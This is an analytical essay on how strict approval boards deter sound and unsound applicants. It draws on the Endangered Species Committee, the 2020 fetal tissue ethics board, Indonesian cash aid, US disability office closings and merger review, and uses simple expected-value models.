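A board with few requests is unlikely to discover that its threshold is wrong. Suppose it has approved five requests and none has led to harm. If each had carried a 45% risk of harm, all five would still have turned out harmless about one time in 20, so this record can't rule out a risk that high. After 100 harmless approvals, the board could rule out a risk much above 3% with the same confidence and might reasonably consider a lower threshold. At five approvals a year, that would take 20 years.

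Applicants also need decisions to learn from. A new board might approve half of all sound requests before anyone knows its approval rate. Applying means giving up 30 for a chance at 100, so it is worthwhile if the chance of approval is above 30%. People with sound requests at first treat every possible rate as equally likely, so they estimate their chance at 50%. There is a one in four chance that the board refuses the first two sound requests. The estimate then drops to 25%, so they all stop applying, and there are no further decisions to correct the mistake.

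Courts face a similar problem, because judges can rule only on the disputes people bring. *Endogenous cases and the evolution of the common law* (Parameswaran, 2018) models a court that doesn't know the ideal rule and learns from its cases. Each ruling changes how people behave, and so which cases come next. In the model, the law eventually settles while some uncertainty remains, and the settled rule may be inefficient.

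*Learning the Law Together* (Cameron and Kornhauser, 2023) reaches a more hopeful result: the judge in its model ends up with the best rule, and gets there faster if people adapt to earlier rulings, because more of the later cases then contain something new. A review board likewise learns more if applicants respond to a refusal by submitting a different kind of request, but it learns less if they respond by submitting nothing.

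Some applicants might apply partly to find out where the threshold lies. Parameswaran and Samuel (2025), in *The Evolution of the Common Law with Strategic Litigants*, show that defendants with long-run interests may provoke test cases because a clearer law benefits them. A company that expects to submit 20 products has a similar reason to test a board's standard early, but a firm with one product doesn't. The board would therefore probably learn most from test requests about the kind of applicant it already knows.

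### When a possible disaster justifies the loss

Defenders of a strict board can accept that all of these losses occur and still think the strictness is justified. According to *Certified Safe*, approval regulation is particularly powerful in industries with an extremely low tolerance for risk. If one false approval could kill thousands of people, losing some sound candidates may be a small loss by comparison.

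An expected-loss calculation can test this reply. Hossain and colleagues weight each kind of error and add up the weighted errors. Here, each sound candidate that goes without approval counts as a loss of 1, whether the board refused it or nobody submitted it, and each false approval counts as a loss of $L$. Suppose the pool is the same 100 sound and 100 unsound candidates, and that large applicants, who pay 10 to apply, own half of each group. Small applicants, who pay 40, own the rest.

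Under the lenient test, everyone applies except the small applicants with unsound candidates. The board makes 10 false approvals and refuses 20 sound candidates, for a loss of $10L + 20$. Under the strict test, only the large applicants with sound candidates apply, and the board approves 15 of their 50. There are no false approvals, but 85 sound candidates go without approval, 50 of them because nobody submitted them. The strict test is better if

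$$10L + 20 > 85$$

which means that $L$ must be above 6.5.

A possible disaster doesn't necessarily make $L$ that large, because most false approvals may do little harm. If a disaster would be as bad as losing a million sound candidates, the chance that a false approval causes one must be above 6.5 in a million for $L$ to be that large. $L$ also depends on how valuable the sound candidates are. In an epidemic, lacking a sound vaccine could itself be the disaster, so $L$ might be small even if false approvals killed people.

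The reply also fails if a less strict test would prevent the same false approvals. Suppose a moderate test passes 50% of sound candidates and 9% of unsound ones. Small applicants with sound candidates apply because they expect to gain 50 from an application that costs them 40, while even large applicants with unsound candidates don't apply because they expect to gain only 9 from one that costs them 10. The board makes no false approvals and approves 50 sound candidates, so the loss is 50 instead of 85. The strict test is therefore worse than the moderate one, however harmful a false approval would be.

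That conclusion depends on applicants knowing whether their candidates are sound. Suppose instead that 10 of the large applicants with unsound candidates believe their candidates are sound, and so apply under every test. The moderate test would then pass 0.9 of them on average and the strict test 0.2. The table gives the total expected loss, with a blanket refusal for comparison.

| | $L$ = 2 | $L$ = 20 | $L$ = 60 | $L$ = 1,000 |
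|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 40 | 220 | 620 | 10,020 |
| Moderate test | 51.8 | 68 | 104 | 950 |
| Strict test | 85.4 | 89 | 97 | 285 |
| Refuse everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each policy is the best in one column. The strict test has the lowest loss only when $L$ is between 50 and 75. Other assumptions would move these limits, but as long as the strict test lets through any unsound candidates, a blanket refusal is better when $L$ is large enough. On these numbers, someone who thinks a false approval is 1,000 times as bad as the loss of a sound candidate has an argument for a ban, not for a board that still approves 15 requests.

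## Boards that approve almost nothing by design, and the charge that they are bans

Someone who wants nearly every request refused can still choose between a ban and a board that hears exceptions. The case for a board is that even a good rule occasionally gives a terrible result. A board that is very hard to convince also gives people a reason to resolve conflicts with the rule before they ask for an exception. The US Endangered Species Committee is often described as a board for rare exceptions. Critics reply that a board can amount to a ban, set up by people who would rather not defend one openly. An American ethics board that reviewed research on human fetal tissue in 2020 faced the charge that it was a ban.

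### An exemption for rare cases

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to carry out, fund or permit anything likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species or harm its critical habitat. In 1978 the Supreme Court applied this rule to stop construction of the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River, because the dam threatened a small fish called the snail darter. Congress amended the Act the same year to create a committee that could grant exemptions. Because the committee can allow a species to die out, people call it the God Squad.

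Six federal officials sit on the Endangered Species Committee: the Secretaries of Agriculture, the Army and the Interior, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The President also appoints a member from each affected state. An exemption needs at least five votes, cast in person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ESA “God Squad” Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). If there are several state members, they share a single vote (Kranz, *When National Security Meets Endangered Species*, 2026).

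A request normally reaches the committee only after a long consultation. The agency behind a project consults the Fish and Wildlife Service about land and freshwater species, or the National Marine Fisheries Service about marine ones. If the service finds that the project would jeopardise a species, it has to look for a "reasonable and prudent alternative", a version of the project that serves the same purpose, is economically and technologically feasible, and does not jeopardise the species.

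An agency that still can't proceed lawfully may apply for an exemption, and so may a state governor or a company that needs a permit. The Secretary of the Interior or of Commerce then has 20 days to check that the applicant consulted in good faith, did the required biological assessments and made no irreversible commitments to the project. If so, the Secretary holds a hearing and writes a report for the committee.

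The committee must grant the exemption if four conditions hold:

- There is no reasonable and prudent alternative.
- The project is in the public interest, and its benefits clearly outweigh those of alternatives that would conserve the species.
- It matters regionally or nationally.
- Nobody made irreversible commitments to it during the consultation.

The committee also has to require measures that limit the harm to the species.

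### The cases before 2026

WTOP News' *Judge won’t block meeting that could exempt Gulf drilling* (2026) reports three earlier meetings of the committee, and Nilsen's *Trump’s ‘God Squad’ chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf* (2026) calls the March 2026 vote the fourth. Neither figure is the number of exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) lists two exemptions before 2026, one in 1979 and one in 1992. The committee's other decision before 2026 was a refusal.

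The committee unanimously denied the Tellico Dam an exemption in early 1979. At about the same time, it unanimously exempted the Greyrocks Dam on the Platte River, which the Fish and Wildlife Service thought would jeopardise the whooping crane. Later that year, Congress passed a law exempting the Tellico Dam.

The 1992 case was about logging in Oregon. The Fish and Wildlife Service found that 52 planned timber sales on federal land would jeopardise the northern spotted owl, and the Bureau of Land Management sought exemptions for 44 of them. According to Kranz, the Secretary of the Interior judged 31 unsuitable, and the committee exempted the other 13 by a split vote. Environmental groups sued, and the Bureau dropped the sales. Three other applicants withdrew their requests between 1979 and 1986, before the committee could decide them.

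The committee is known for severity because it has had so few requests to decide. Before 2026 it had approved two of the three requests it decided, or 67%. If each timber sale counts as a separate request, it had approved 14 of 46, or 30%. Both rates are far above the 5% approval rate of the three hypothetical boards.

### How most conflicts end

Conflicts between projects and species usually end before anyone asks for an exemption. Evans, Malcom and Li (2019), in *Novel data show expert wildlife agencies are important to endangered species protection*, examined National Marine Fisheries Service records from January 2000 to June 2017. Of 4,934 formal consultations, 72 (1.5%) found that a project would jeopardise a species. The service offered an alternative in every case, so it stopped no project outright. None of these projects would have met the committee's first condition unless the committee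 had disagreed with the service about the alternative.

These records don't show that the committee's strictness caused the settlements. The service has to look for an alternative however strict the committee is, and an agency that rejects the alternative risks breaking the law.

Still, a stricter committee could deter some applications. Suppose the alternative would cost an agency 20 more than its original plan, and applying for an exemption would cost 10. Applying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 50%. The agency would apply if the committee approved 80% of such requests, but would accept the alternative if it approved 30%.

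A high threshold also does less harm here than in the drug examples. A company that doesn't apply for approval can't sell its drug, but an agency that doesn't apply for an exemption can usually still build its project if it pays for modifications.

The study has two important limits. It covers only the National Marine Fisheries Service, while all three of the committee's decisions before 2026 concerned species under the Fish and Wildlife Service. And an agency can decide on its own authority that a project will have no effect on any listed species, in which case no expert service reviews it. When agencies and the fisheries service disagreed about a project's effects, the agencies had underestimated them 71% of the time, taking the service's view as correct. In 22 consultations, the agency had expected no harm and the service found jeopardy. Some conflicts may therefore stay away from the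 committee because nobody has noticed them. (Some of the study's authors worked for Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group.)

### The Gulf exemption of 2026

Under the Act's second route to an exemption, the committee "shall grant" one if the Secretary of Defense finds it necessary for national security. The Act doesn't define national security or specify what such a finding must contain. Nobody had used this route before 2026.

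In January 2025, as part of his declaration of an energy emergency, President Trump ordered the committee to meet at least quarterly to consider exemptions. It didn't meet that year because nobody had applied for one.

In May 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service published its opinion on oil and gas activities across 95 million acres of the Gulf of Mexico. It concluded that ships serving the industry were likely to strike and kill Rice's whales, and so jeopardise the survival of a species with about 50 members left. It also identified an alternative, a set of measures to prevent the strikes. The Congressional Research Service reports that the oil companies had been following such measures. Environmental groups sued because they thought the opinion underestimated the risks. Louisiana and industry groups also sued, arguing that the risks were overestimated.

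On 13 March 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, wrote to the Secretary of the Interior that national security required an exemption for all these activities. He was mainly concerned that a court might strike down the opinion and disrupt oil production. The United States was at war with Iran, and oil supplies were already short. At the committee's meeting on 31 March, he argued that lawsuits made it impossible for energy companies to plan and invest.

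The committee voted unanimously for the exemption, which covers existing leases and new ones issued through 2029. Its members generally said Hegseth's finding left them no discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee said it didn't have to require protective measures, because nobody had submitted an application, and that the measures in Hegseth's findings would be enough in any case.

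The committee approved the Gulf exemption without applying its ordinary test. Under that test, the request would probably have failed the first condition, because the fisheries service had already found an alternative.

Opponents have so far failed to get a ruling on whether this was lawful. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, asked a federal judge to stop the meeting, and he refused on 27 March. On 25 June a court in Maryland dismissed the environmental groups' challenge to the 2025 opinion because the exemption had made the challenge moot, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision* (2026). In November the district court in Washington dismissed three challenges to the exemption itself within eight days, according to RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026). The court held that only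 the federal appeals courts could hear them.

Environmental groups had also petitioned the appeals courts, but they later asked to drop those petitions. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026), a law firm's note of 1 December, says they had 60 days to appeal the district court's decision. In the case that remains before the Fifth Circuit, oil and gas interests dispute the committee's power to attach protective measures to an exemption. The court has set argument for 6 January 2027.

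Even if the committee's ordinary threshold is as high as ever, it encourages agencies to accept alternatives only if they expect no easier way out. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether others could use the national-security route, for example for water supply or fishing. If agencies start to count on that route, they will have less reason to compromise during consultation.

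### The fetal tissue board

Researchers use human fetal tissue to study early development and diseases such as HIV, often by transplanting it into mice to give them a human immune system. Much of the tissue comes from elective abortions. In June 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended such research in National Institutes of Health (NIH) laboratories. It also announced that an ethics board would review proposals from outside researchers who wanted money from NIH, the main federal funder of medical research.

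The Charlotte Lozier Institute's *A Policy and Funding Evaluation Of Human Fetal Tissue Research* sets out the new rules. (The institute opposes the use of tissue from abortions, and its vice president, David Prentice, sat on the ethics board.) From 25 September 2019, applicants had to justify their use of the tissue, explain why no alternative would do and how they had established this, and describe how donors gave consent. A proposal also had to pass NIH's usual two stages of scientific review before it went to the board.

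This board's legal role was nearly the opposite of an ordinary review board's. Under the law that HHS used, the Secretary could refuse to fund research on ethical grounds only if a majority of the board advised him to refuse, or if he found the board's advice to fund it arbitrary and capricious. An administration that wanted to refuse such proposals on ethical grounds therefore had a reason to convene a board.

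HHS established the board in February 2020, and the Secretary, Alex Azar, appointed its 15 members. The law required at least one lawyer, one ethicist, one practising physician and one theologian, and a third to half of the members had to be accomplished scientists. The chair was Paige Comstock Cunningham, the interim president of Taylor University in Indiana. Other members came from research universities, the National Catholic Bioethics Center and the ethics committee of the Catholic Medical Association.

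The board met once, by video, on 31 July 2020. HHS announced the members' names that morning, according to Pierce in *NIH Holds Meeting of Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board*. After a short public session, the members discussed 14 proposals in private. A letter from House Oversight Committee Democrats (2020) cites a press report that the private session lasted five hours, which would average about 21 minutes per proposal.

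Members could vote only to advise withholding funds or to advise not withholding them. NIH's *Report of the Human Fetal Tissue Research Ethics Advisory Board* (2020) gives the result for each proposal:

| Votes to withhold funds | Votes not to withhold | Number of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 14 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 2 | 1 |
| 12 | 3 | 1 |
| 11 | 3 (one member had a conflict of interest) | 2 |
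| 10 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 1 |

The board thus advised Azar to withhold funds from 13 of the 14. Azar had the final say.

### The reasons for the thirteen refusals

Many of the objections concerned problems an applicant could have fixed. One of the two proposals voted down unanimously lacked consent documents for some of its tissue suppliers and didn't say exactly how much tissue the researchers needed. The other gave no sign that the researchers had searched the literature for alternatives. In other proposals, members criticised thin literature reviews and consent forms that didn't promise that donation would leave the method of abortion unchanged.

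Other objections were harder to answer. One member found a study "too interwoven with the practice of abortion". Another asked whether a woman in that situation could ever give valid consent to donate. Several members repeatedly suggested using tissue from miscarriages, but others replied that such tissue is often abnormal and usually in worse condition by the time anyone collects it.

The only proposal that won a majority would use tissue already in storage. If the project succeeded, later studies would no longer need fetal tissue for the model it was developing. Stored tissue alone wasn't enough to win a majority, since the board voted 11 to 3 against another project whose human samples had all been collected earlier.

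A few applicants faced contradictory demands. NIH had invited proposals to develop alternatives to fetal tissue and required researchers to compare the new models with existing ones made from it. When the board considered the proposal that lost by one vote, some members objected that the researchers were using the tissue only for a comparison. Some members also said they would support certain projects if the researchers removed the fetal tissue, but the ballot had no such option.

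### Was it a ban?

Two members wrote in a dissent that HHS had chosen a large majority of people already on record against any fetal tissue research, to block as many projects as possible. They added that the result would be self-defeating, because it stopped comparisons that might have let researchers use less fetal tissue. A researcher quoted by the House Oversight Committee Democrats called the board "a ban disguised as an ethics committee". Nearly 70 organisations, including the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), asked Azar to reject the board's advice. They wrote in a letter published by AAMC (2020) that the board's unbalanced membership suggested a predetermined objective.

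Supporters thought the board had corrected an older bias. In the National Catholic Register's *Pro-Lifers Hail HHS Ethics Board’s Findings Against Fetal Tissue Research*, a representative of an anti-abortion group argued that earlier expert panels had leaned heavily the other way. The president of National Right to Life said the public should expect an ethical review of research it pays for. The Charlotte Lozier Institute pointed to the unanimous and nearly unanimous votes, which the critics' account doesn't explain well. It also noted that researchers could still apply for funding for projects that didn't use tissue from abortions.

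But some of the praise supports the critics. Catholic News Service's *NIH board votes against funding most research proposals using fetal tissue* reports that Archbishop Joseph Naumann, who chaired the US bishops' committee on abortion, thanked the administration for keeping its commitment to end federal funding of such research. Someone who opposes all public funding of this research has little use for case-by-case review except as a way to end that funding.

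Only six of the 15 members voted against the successful proposal, so at most six can have voted against all 14. The board unanimously refused two proposals, so no member voted to fund everything. A different choice of members would have made a limited difference. If three votes to withhold had gone the other way on each proposal, four more proposals could have won a majority, and nine would still have lost.

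The evidence on deterrence is weak because the published counts cover funded projects, not applications. The Charlotte Lozier Institute found 144 outside projects with NIH money in the 2019 fiscal year, 35 of which were due to end in 2020. The board received only 14 proposals, new projects and renewals combined. The new rules may have deterred some researchers, but others took a one-year extension or may have failed the scientific review. The institute's count also includes projects that used tissue from miscarriages.

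NIH (2026) says funded research with fetal tissue declined steadily after 2019, to 77 projects in 2024. The agency may not have counted projects the same way as the institute, so the drop from 144 to 77 isn't a reliable measure. The decline also continued after the restrictions ended, so the board can hardly be the only cause. Better alternatives may have reduced demand, and some researchers may have avoided work that a later administration could stop again.

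### From a board to an open ban

By law, the board ended 30 days after it submitted its report. The Biden administration lifted the restrictions on outside researchers (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH funded research*, 2026). On 22 January 2026, under the second Trump administration, NIH stopped funding all research that uses tissue from elective abortions, in its own laboratories and elsewhere. HHS announced the same restriction for grants and contracts across the department.

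The new policy still allows research with tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, and researchers with current grants can move their money to permitted work, according to UCSF's *NIH Fetal Tissue Change of Policy*. It also allows cell lines created from fetal cells years ago. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected that researchers still can't answer some questions with the available alternatives. Prentice, the former board member, welcomed the policy in The Washington Stand's *NIH Discontinues Fetal Tissue Research Funding* (2026).

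The 2026 ban is stricter than the board was, since it would have excluded even the one proposal the board supported. But it at least lets applicants know where they stand. In 2020, 14 research teams wrote detailed ethical justifications and passed two rounds of scientific review before learning that 13 had failed. An open ban would have saved them that work and required HHS to defend the prohibition itself, rather than point to weaknesses in each proposal.

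### Telling a strict board from a ban

One way to tell a strict board from a ban is to ask whether the best request a real applicant could make would meet the stated standard. Such a request could meet the Endangered Species Committee's standard, since a dam and 13 timber sales did. For the fetal tissue board, the answer depends on whose standard one uses. An applicant could have supplied a missing consent form or a longer literature review, but could not have satisfied a member who thought valid consent was impossible.

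A strict board should also give reasons that explain why one request succeeded and another failed. The fetal tissue board published comments on every proposal, but these list members' individual opinions without showing which ones decided the vote. The consent forms in the successful proposal failed to promise unchanged medical treatment, and so did the forms in a proposal that lost 14 to 1. An applicant could not have known whether correcting the forms would change the result. In the Gulf case, the committee's reason was that it had no choice, so anyone who wants to examine the merits has to look at Hegseth's findings.

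It also matters whether the members could be persuaded either way. Azar chose the fetal tissue board for a single meeting, and many of its members had already taken public positions on the subject. Congress fixed most of the seats on the Endangered Species Committee by office, so nobody can pack it for one case in the same way. But its federal members serve the President, so it isn't independent. After the Oregon vote, environmental groups alleged that the White House had privately contacted members about the case. An appeals court ordered a hearing on the allegation, but the Bureau of Land Management dropped the timber sales before the court could rule on the exemption.

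The last test is whether an applicant can revise a request and try again. I give this test the most weight because it can partly make up for failures on the others. If a board gives vague reasons or has a few members who cannot be persuaded, applicants may still learn over several attempts what a majority will accept. In a consultation over an endangered species, the agency and the expert service can rework a project before anyone requests an exemption. The fetal tissue board could not ask for changes, and it ceased to exist soon after its report. Researchers could drop the fetal tissue and apply for a different project, but those with a fixable consent form had no board to resubmit it to.

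## Who stays away when applying gets harder

Defenders of strict boards expect that most people who give up on applying had unsound requests, while critics expect that many had sound ones. The most useful measurements come from areas other than safety review: cash aid in Indonesia, disability benefits in the United States, bank loans and company mergers.

To measure who stays away, researchers need information about people who never applied. They can survey everyone eligible and then see who applies. They can also compare approvals before and after applying gets harder, if the test stays the same. Suppose a board approves 50 of 100 requests, the paperwork then gets longer, and the board now approves 45 of 80. Only 5 of the 20 missing requests would have succeeded, so the paperwork mostly kept unsound requests away. If the board had instead approved 35 of 80, then 15 of the 20 missing requests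 would have been sound by its own standard. Researchers can learn little from the approval rate alone, but they can learn from a change in it if only the burden of applying has changed.

### Cash aid in Indonesia

In 2011 the Indonesian government extended a programme for very poor families to new areas. The programme paid about \$130 a year for up to six years. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment the researchers ran in 400 villages during the expansion. The test for aid was essentially the same everywhere, with about 30 questions on things such as roof material and whether the family owned a motorbike. In 200 villages, officials listed likely households, visited them and enrolled those who passed. In the other 200, households had to travel to a registration site, queue and take the test there. A survey firm had already recorded the consumption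 of 3,998 households, so the researchers knew how poor the non-applicants were.

Poor households applied far more often than richer ones. About 61% of households at the 5th percentile of consumption applied, compared with 39% in the middle and 10% at the 95th percentile. Of the poorest 5%, 16% received aid in the villages that required applications and 7% in the villages with home visits. In the richer half, where nobody should have qualified, 1% received aid in the application villages and 2.5% in the home-visit villages. Only 159 of the surveyed households received aid, so these shares are imprecise. But after adding 745 more recipients to the sample, Alatas and her co-authors still found that consumption was 18% to 19% lower among recipients who had applied than among those in the home-visit villages.

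Applying cost an average household about \$1.70 in time and travel, very little compared with \$780 in benefits over six years. In the model that Alatas and colleagues fitted to the results, better-off households stayed away mainly because they expected to fail the test. A household with median consumption had a 3.6% chance of passing. Defenders of high thresholds say deterrence works this way, and here it worked well. The applicants were even poorer than their possessions suggested, so the decision to apply was a sign of poverty that the test missed.

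The experiment gives much less support for imposing heavy burdens. About 40% of the very poor didn't apply even when the burden was this low. The researchers also randomly placed some registration sites further away. Fewer people applied at those sites, but the applicants were no poorer as a group. One possible reason is that a longer journey is a greater burden on someone who walks than on someone who can afford the bus. The comparison with home visits also makes the application process look a little better than it should, because officials interviewed only about 35% of households and may have overlooked some of the poorest.

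### Disability benefits in the United States

Social Security field offices help people fill in claims for disability benefits, but other officials make the medical decisions. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 office closings from 2000 onwards. They compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later.

After a closing, applications fell by 10% and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16%. Each postal area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards per quarter. Nearly 80% of the missing applications would therefore have succeeded, compared with about 55% of all applications in the comparison areas. In this case, the burden mostly deterred people who qualified, as critics of strict boards would expect.

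The losses differed greatly with the strength of the claim:

| Result of the claim | Fall in applications | People deterred for every 10 in the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Never approved | 4.8% | 10 |
| Refused at first, approved on appeal | 34% | 20 |
| Approved at once, condition might improve | 17% | 14 |
| Approved at once, no improvement expected | 3.3% | 0.4 |

People with the clearest cases nearly all kept applying. Applications fell most among people whose eligibility was hard to recognise, those whom examiners refused at first but the agency eventually accepted. People who would never qualify applied almost as often as before. Deshpande and Li found that this last group was much more likely to have had little or no income from work in the two years before applying, which may explain why they still applied.

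Applications fell by 14% among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5% among college graduates. Applications to the programme for people with a work history, which accepted online claims, fell by 7%. The drop was about twice as large in the programme for people with low incomes, which didn't accept them.

The extra trouble was small. Drivers needed about 10 more minutes to reach an office, visitors waited about 5 more minutes, and offices took 3.4 more days to process a claim. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in applications to crowding at the remaining offices and only 4% to distance. They estimate that people behaved as if an hour of their time were worth about \$100, far more than most could earn. If people applied whenever $p \times R > c$, and $c$ included only time and travel, the loss would have been much smaller. Some people may have given too much weight to immediate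 trouble, or taken the closing as a sign that the agency would refuse them.

The 16% figure has a weakness. If office staff make claims stronger, some people may have applied without help and lost a case they would have won with it. Deshpande and Li think this is unlikely to matter much but can't rule it out.

Whether the closings did more harm than good also depends on how strict the approval standard should be. By the government's own standard, their social costs were 5.4 times their benefits. If people approved only on appeal didn't deserve the money, the ratio falls to 1.5. If only people with no prospect of improvement deserved it, the ratio falls to 0.4, meaning the closings did more good than harm.

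Application paperwork in the US doesn't always deter the people most in need. Deshpande and Li cite a field experiment by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, who offered help with food-stamp applications to households that probably qualified but hadn't enrolled. The help brought in healthier people entitled to smaller benefits, which suggests that the paperwork had mainly deterred the less needy.

### Firms that expect a refusal

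Closing an office makes applying harder without changing the standard for approval. Strict boards also deter people who fear being refused, but the evidence on that effect comes mainly from firms.

For bank loans, the American evidence favours the defenders. Han and colleagues found that riskier small firms were more likely to be discouraged from applying, and that their discouragement increased with the length of their relationship with lenders. A firm that has dealt with a bank for years probably has a better idea of what the bank thinks of it. But the study was observational, so longer relationships may not be the cause.

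Estimates of how many discouraged firms could have borrowed vary widely. Ferrando and Mulier put the share at 8%, while British estimates from around the financial crisis put it at just over half. Both are based on whether a bank would probably have approved the loan.

Merger review is a closer match for a review board. A competition authority can clear a merger outright, clear it on conditions (often that the firms sell part of the business), clear it but monitor the firms afterwards, or block it. *Settle for Now but Block for Tomorrow* (Seldeslachts, Clougherty and Barros, 2008) uses yearly figures from 28 jurisdictions between 1992 and 2005. After a 10% rise in blocked mergers, firms filed 1.3% to 1.8% fewer mergers the next year. Conditional approvals did not deter filings, which if anything rose slightly afterwards, and monitoring made no difference.

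Their explanation is that a block takes away all the profit from a merger, while conditions let the firms keep some of it. Firms judge what the authority will accept partly by watching what happens to other firms' proposals. If it starts approving on conditions what it used to block, they have more reason to propose a doubtful merger.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Mergers come in waves, and Seldeslachts and colleagues could only adjust for this statistically, using past filings, economic growth and share prices. In one version of their analysis, each additional block led to at least 43 fewer filings the following year. A VoxEU column gives a much lower figure for the Netherlands of 7.5 potential mergers affected by each enforcement action, but this covers conditional approvals as well as blocks.

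It is also unclear which mergers were deterred. Seldeslachts and his co-authors think harmful ones are more likely to be, but say their data can't show it. By 2005 authorities were taking action of any kind against only about 5% of filings. If the 43 deterred mergers had been typical, an authority would have objected to about two of them. So either the deterred mergers were much worse than average, or each block deterred dozens of harmless ones.

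The other evidence they review is mixed. A survey by Deloitte for Britain's Office of Fair Trading indicated that merger policy rarely deterred mergers that were good for competition. But Eckbo compared American mergers with Canadian ones from before 1985, when Canada didn't enforce merger law. If American enforcement had been deterring harmful mergers, the Canadian ones should have looked more harmful, but he found no sign of this.

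In *The Deterrence Effects of U.S. Merger Policy Instruments*, Clougherty and Seldeslachts (2011) examined the number and kind of mergers proposed in individual American industries between 1986 and 1999. They found significant deterrence where the authorities challenged more mergers. Barros, Clougherty and Seldeslachts argue in *How to Measure the Deterrence Effects of Merger Policy* that the number of proposals is the better indicator of a change in policy. They may be right about detecting whether an authority has become tougher, but the number alone can't show whether the deterred mergers were harmful.

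Unpredictable decisions may also put firms off. de Bodt, Cousin and colleagues cite the merger of Sprint and T-Mobile, which American regulators discouraged in 2014 and allowed four years later. A firm planning a sound merger might reasonably wait for a change of government.

### When a burden favours sound applicants

The rule $p \times R > c$ helps explain why the answers differ. As applying gets harder, the first to leave are those for whom the cost $c$ was already a large share of the expected gain $p \times R$. The burden therefore tends to favour sound applicants if this share is smaller for them than for unsound ones. (How much it improves the mix also depends on how many applicants of each kind were close to giving up.)

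The chance $p$ in this rule is the applicant's own estimate, so applicants need to know how good their candidates are and what the board wants. Indonesian households knew what they owned, and before registration a local organisation held meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor and give examples of the questions. American disability claimants had a harder judgement to make, and many of those who stayed away had the kind of claim that examiners themselves get wrong the first time.

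The cost $c$ shouldn't fall more heavily on sound applicants. Economists have long argued that queues and forms deter the better-off because their time is worth more. Deshpande and Li show that the same model gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort that less able people find harder. A long safety dossier could be easy for a company with a regulatory department, whatever the quality of its product. A physical test is more likely to favour sound applicants, because a safe design may pass the first time while a flawed one has to be changed and retested.

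The reward $R$ can be larger for unsound applicants. In the model of Seldeslachts and colleagues, mergers that restrict competition more are also more profitable for the firms. Suppose a harmful merger is worth 300 and has a 20% chance of approval, while a harmless one is worth 50 and has a 90% chance. The expected gain is 60 from the harmful merger and 45 from the harmless one. If applying costs 50, firms will apply only for the harmful merger.

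Refusals also need to help applicants judge their own chances. Suppose applicants with sound requests think they have a 60% chance of approval, those with unsound requests think they have a 20% chance, and the effort of applying is worth 40% of the reward. Only applicants with sound requests apply. If the board then refuses a request without giving reasons, and everybody halves their estimate, applicants with sound requests stop applying too. The refusal deters only sound requests, since applicants with unsound ones were already staying away. If the board had explained the refusal clearly, applicants whose requests didn't share the fault would have had no reason to lower their estimates.

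### How far this applies to safety boards

A safety board may decide only a few cases a year, so applicants have few past decisions to learn from. By contrast, the Indonesian government could describe a fixed test to whole villages, and firms planning a merger can study many earlier decisions. If a safety board has published two refusals, a laboratory with a different kind of project can't tell much about its own prospects. Laboratories would probably misjudge their chances more often, with some applying for projects the board will refuse and others holding back projects it would have approved.

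The harm from an unsafe project may also fall on people outside it. The owner then has no reason to hold back except the chance that the board will refuse. If the board is bad at spotting the danger, the owner can expect approval and will apply. Mergers are similar, since customers are harmed when competition falls, but the merger studies provide the least evidence about who stays away. The clearest evidence comes from households applying for benefits, which are very different from laboratories or drug companies.

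Applicants to a safety board may also misjudge their own risk. Suppose there are 50 safe and 50 unsafe projects, and the owners of 20 unsafe projects have overlooked the danger, while the owners of 10 safe ones worry about a danger that isn't there. If everyone who believes their project is unsafe stays away, the board receives 40 safe projects and 20 unsafe ones, so the unsafe share falls from half to a third. But the owners of those 20 unsafe projects know them best and still missed the dangers, so reviewers will probably find them harder to catch too.

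The household studies are better evidence of the harm burdens do than of the benefits of deterrence. If minor inconveniences could deter Americans with valid disability claims, long forms and slow answers could plausibly deter a small research group with a safe project. The success in Indonesia depended on applicants knowing their own circumstances, but people with risky projects may not know how risky those projects are.

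Better evidence would start with a list of possible projects made before anyone decided whether to apply. A funder could ask laboratories to register short descriptions of projects they were considering, and independent experts could rate the risks and benefits without knowing which ones later went to the board. The experts could also rate proposals that virologists have already shelved, though the virologists may misremember why they dropped them. If the new rules then took effect at some institutions a year earlier than at others, researchers could compare the projects that were dropped with those that went ahead. They would need to report the results under more than one standard of acceptable risk, because the disability study shows how much the conclusion can depend on the standard.

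A board could test its paperwork more easily by offering help with applications to half of the eligible institutions, chosen at random. Reviewers wouldn't know who had received help. If the additional requests did at least as well as the usual ones, the paperwork had been keeping many sound projects out. To test the threshold itself, researchers would still need ratings of projects that nobody submitted, and they would probably have few to work with. If experts judged 24 of 40 unsubmitted projects to be sound, the estimated share of sound projects would be 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

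## What keeps applicants away, and what they do instead

A board can lose applicants because its standard is high, or because its review is slow, secret or confusing. It can fix the review without changing the standard, but it can win back applicants deterred by the standard only by approving requests that it would now refuse.

Delay alone can deter applicants as strongly as a high approval threshold. Suppose a research project would be worth 100 if it started today, and loses 30% of its remaining value with each year of waiting because rivals publish first and trained staff leave. Applying takes work worth 20, and the board approves half of such projects. If the board decides at once, the expected value of applying is 50 before subtracting that work, so the project's owner applies. If the board takes three years, the expected value falls to about 17, and the owner doesn't apply. For the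 owner, the wait is as bad as a cut in the chance of approval from 50% to 17%. The delay doesn't improve the screening, since an unsound project with a 10% chance of approval wasn't worth submitting even to the fast board.

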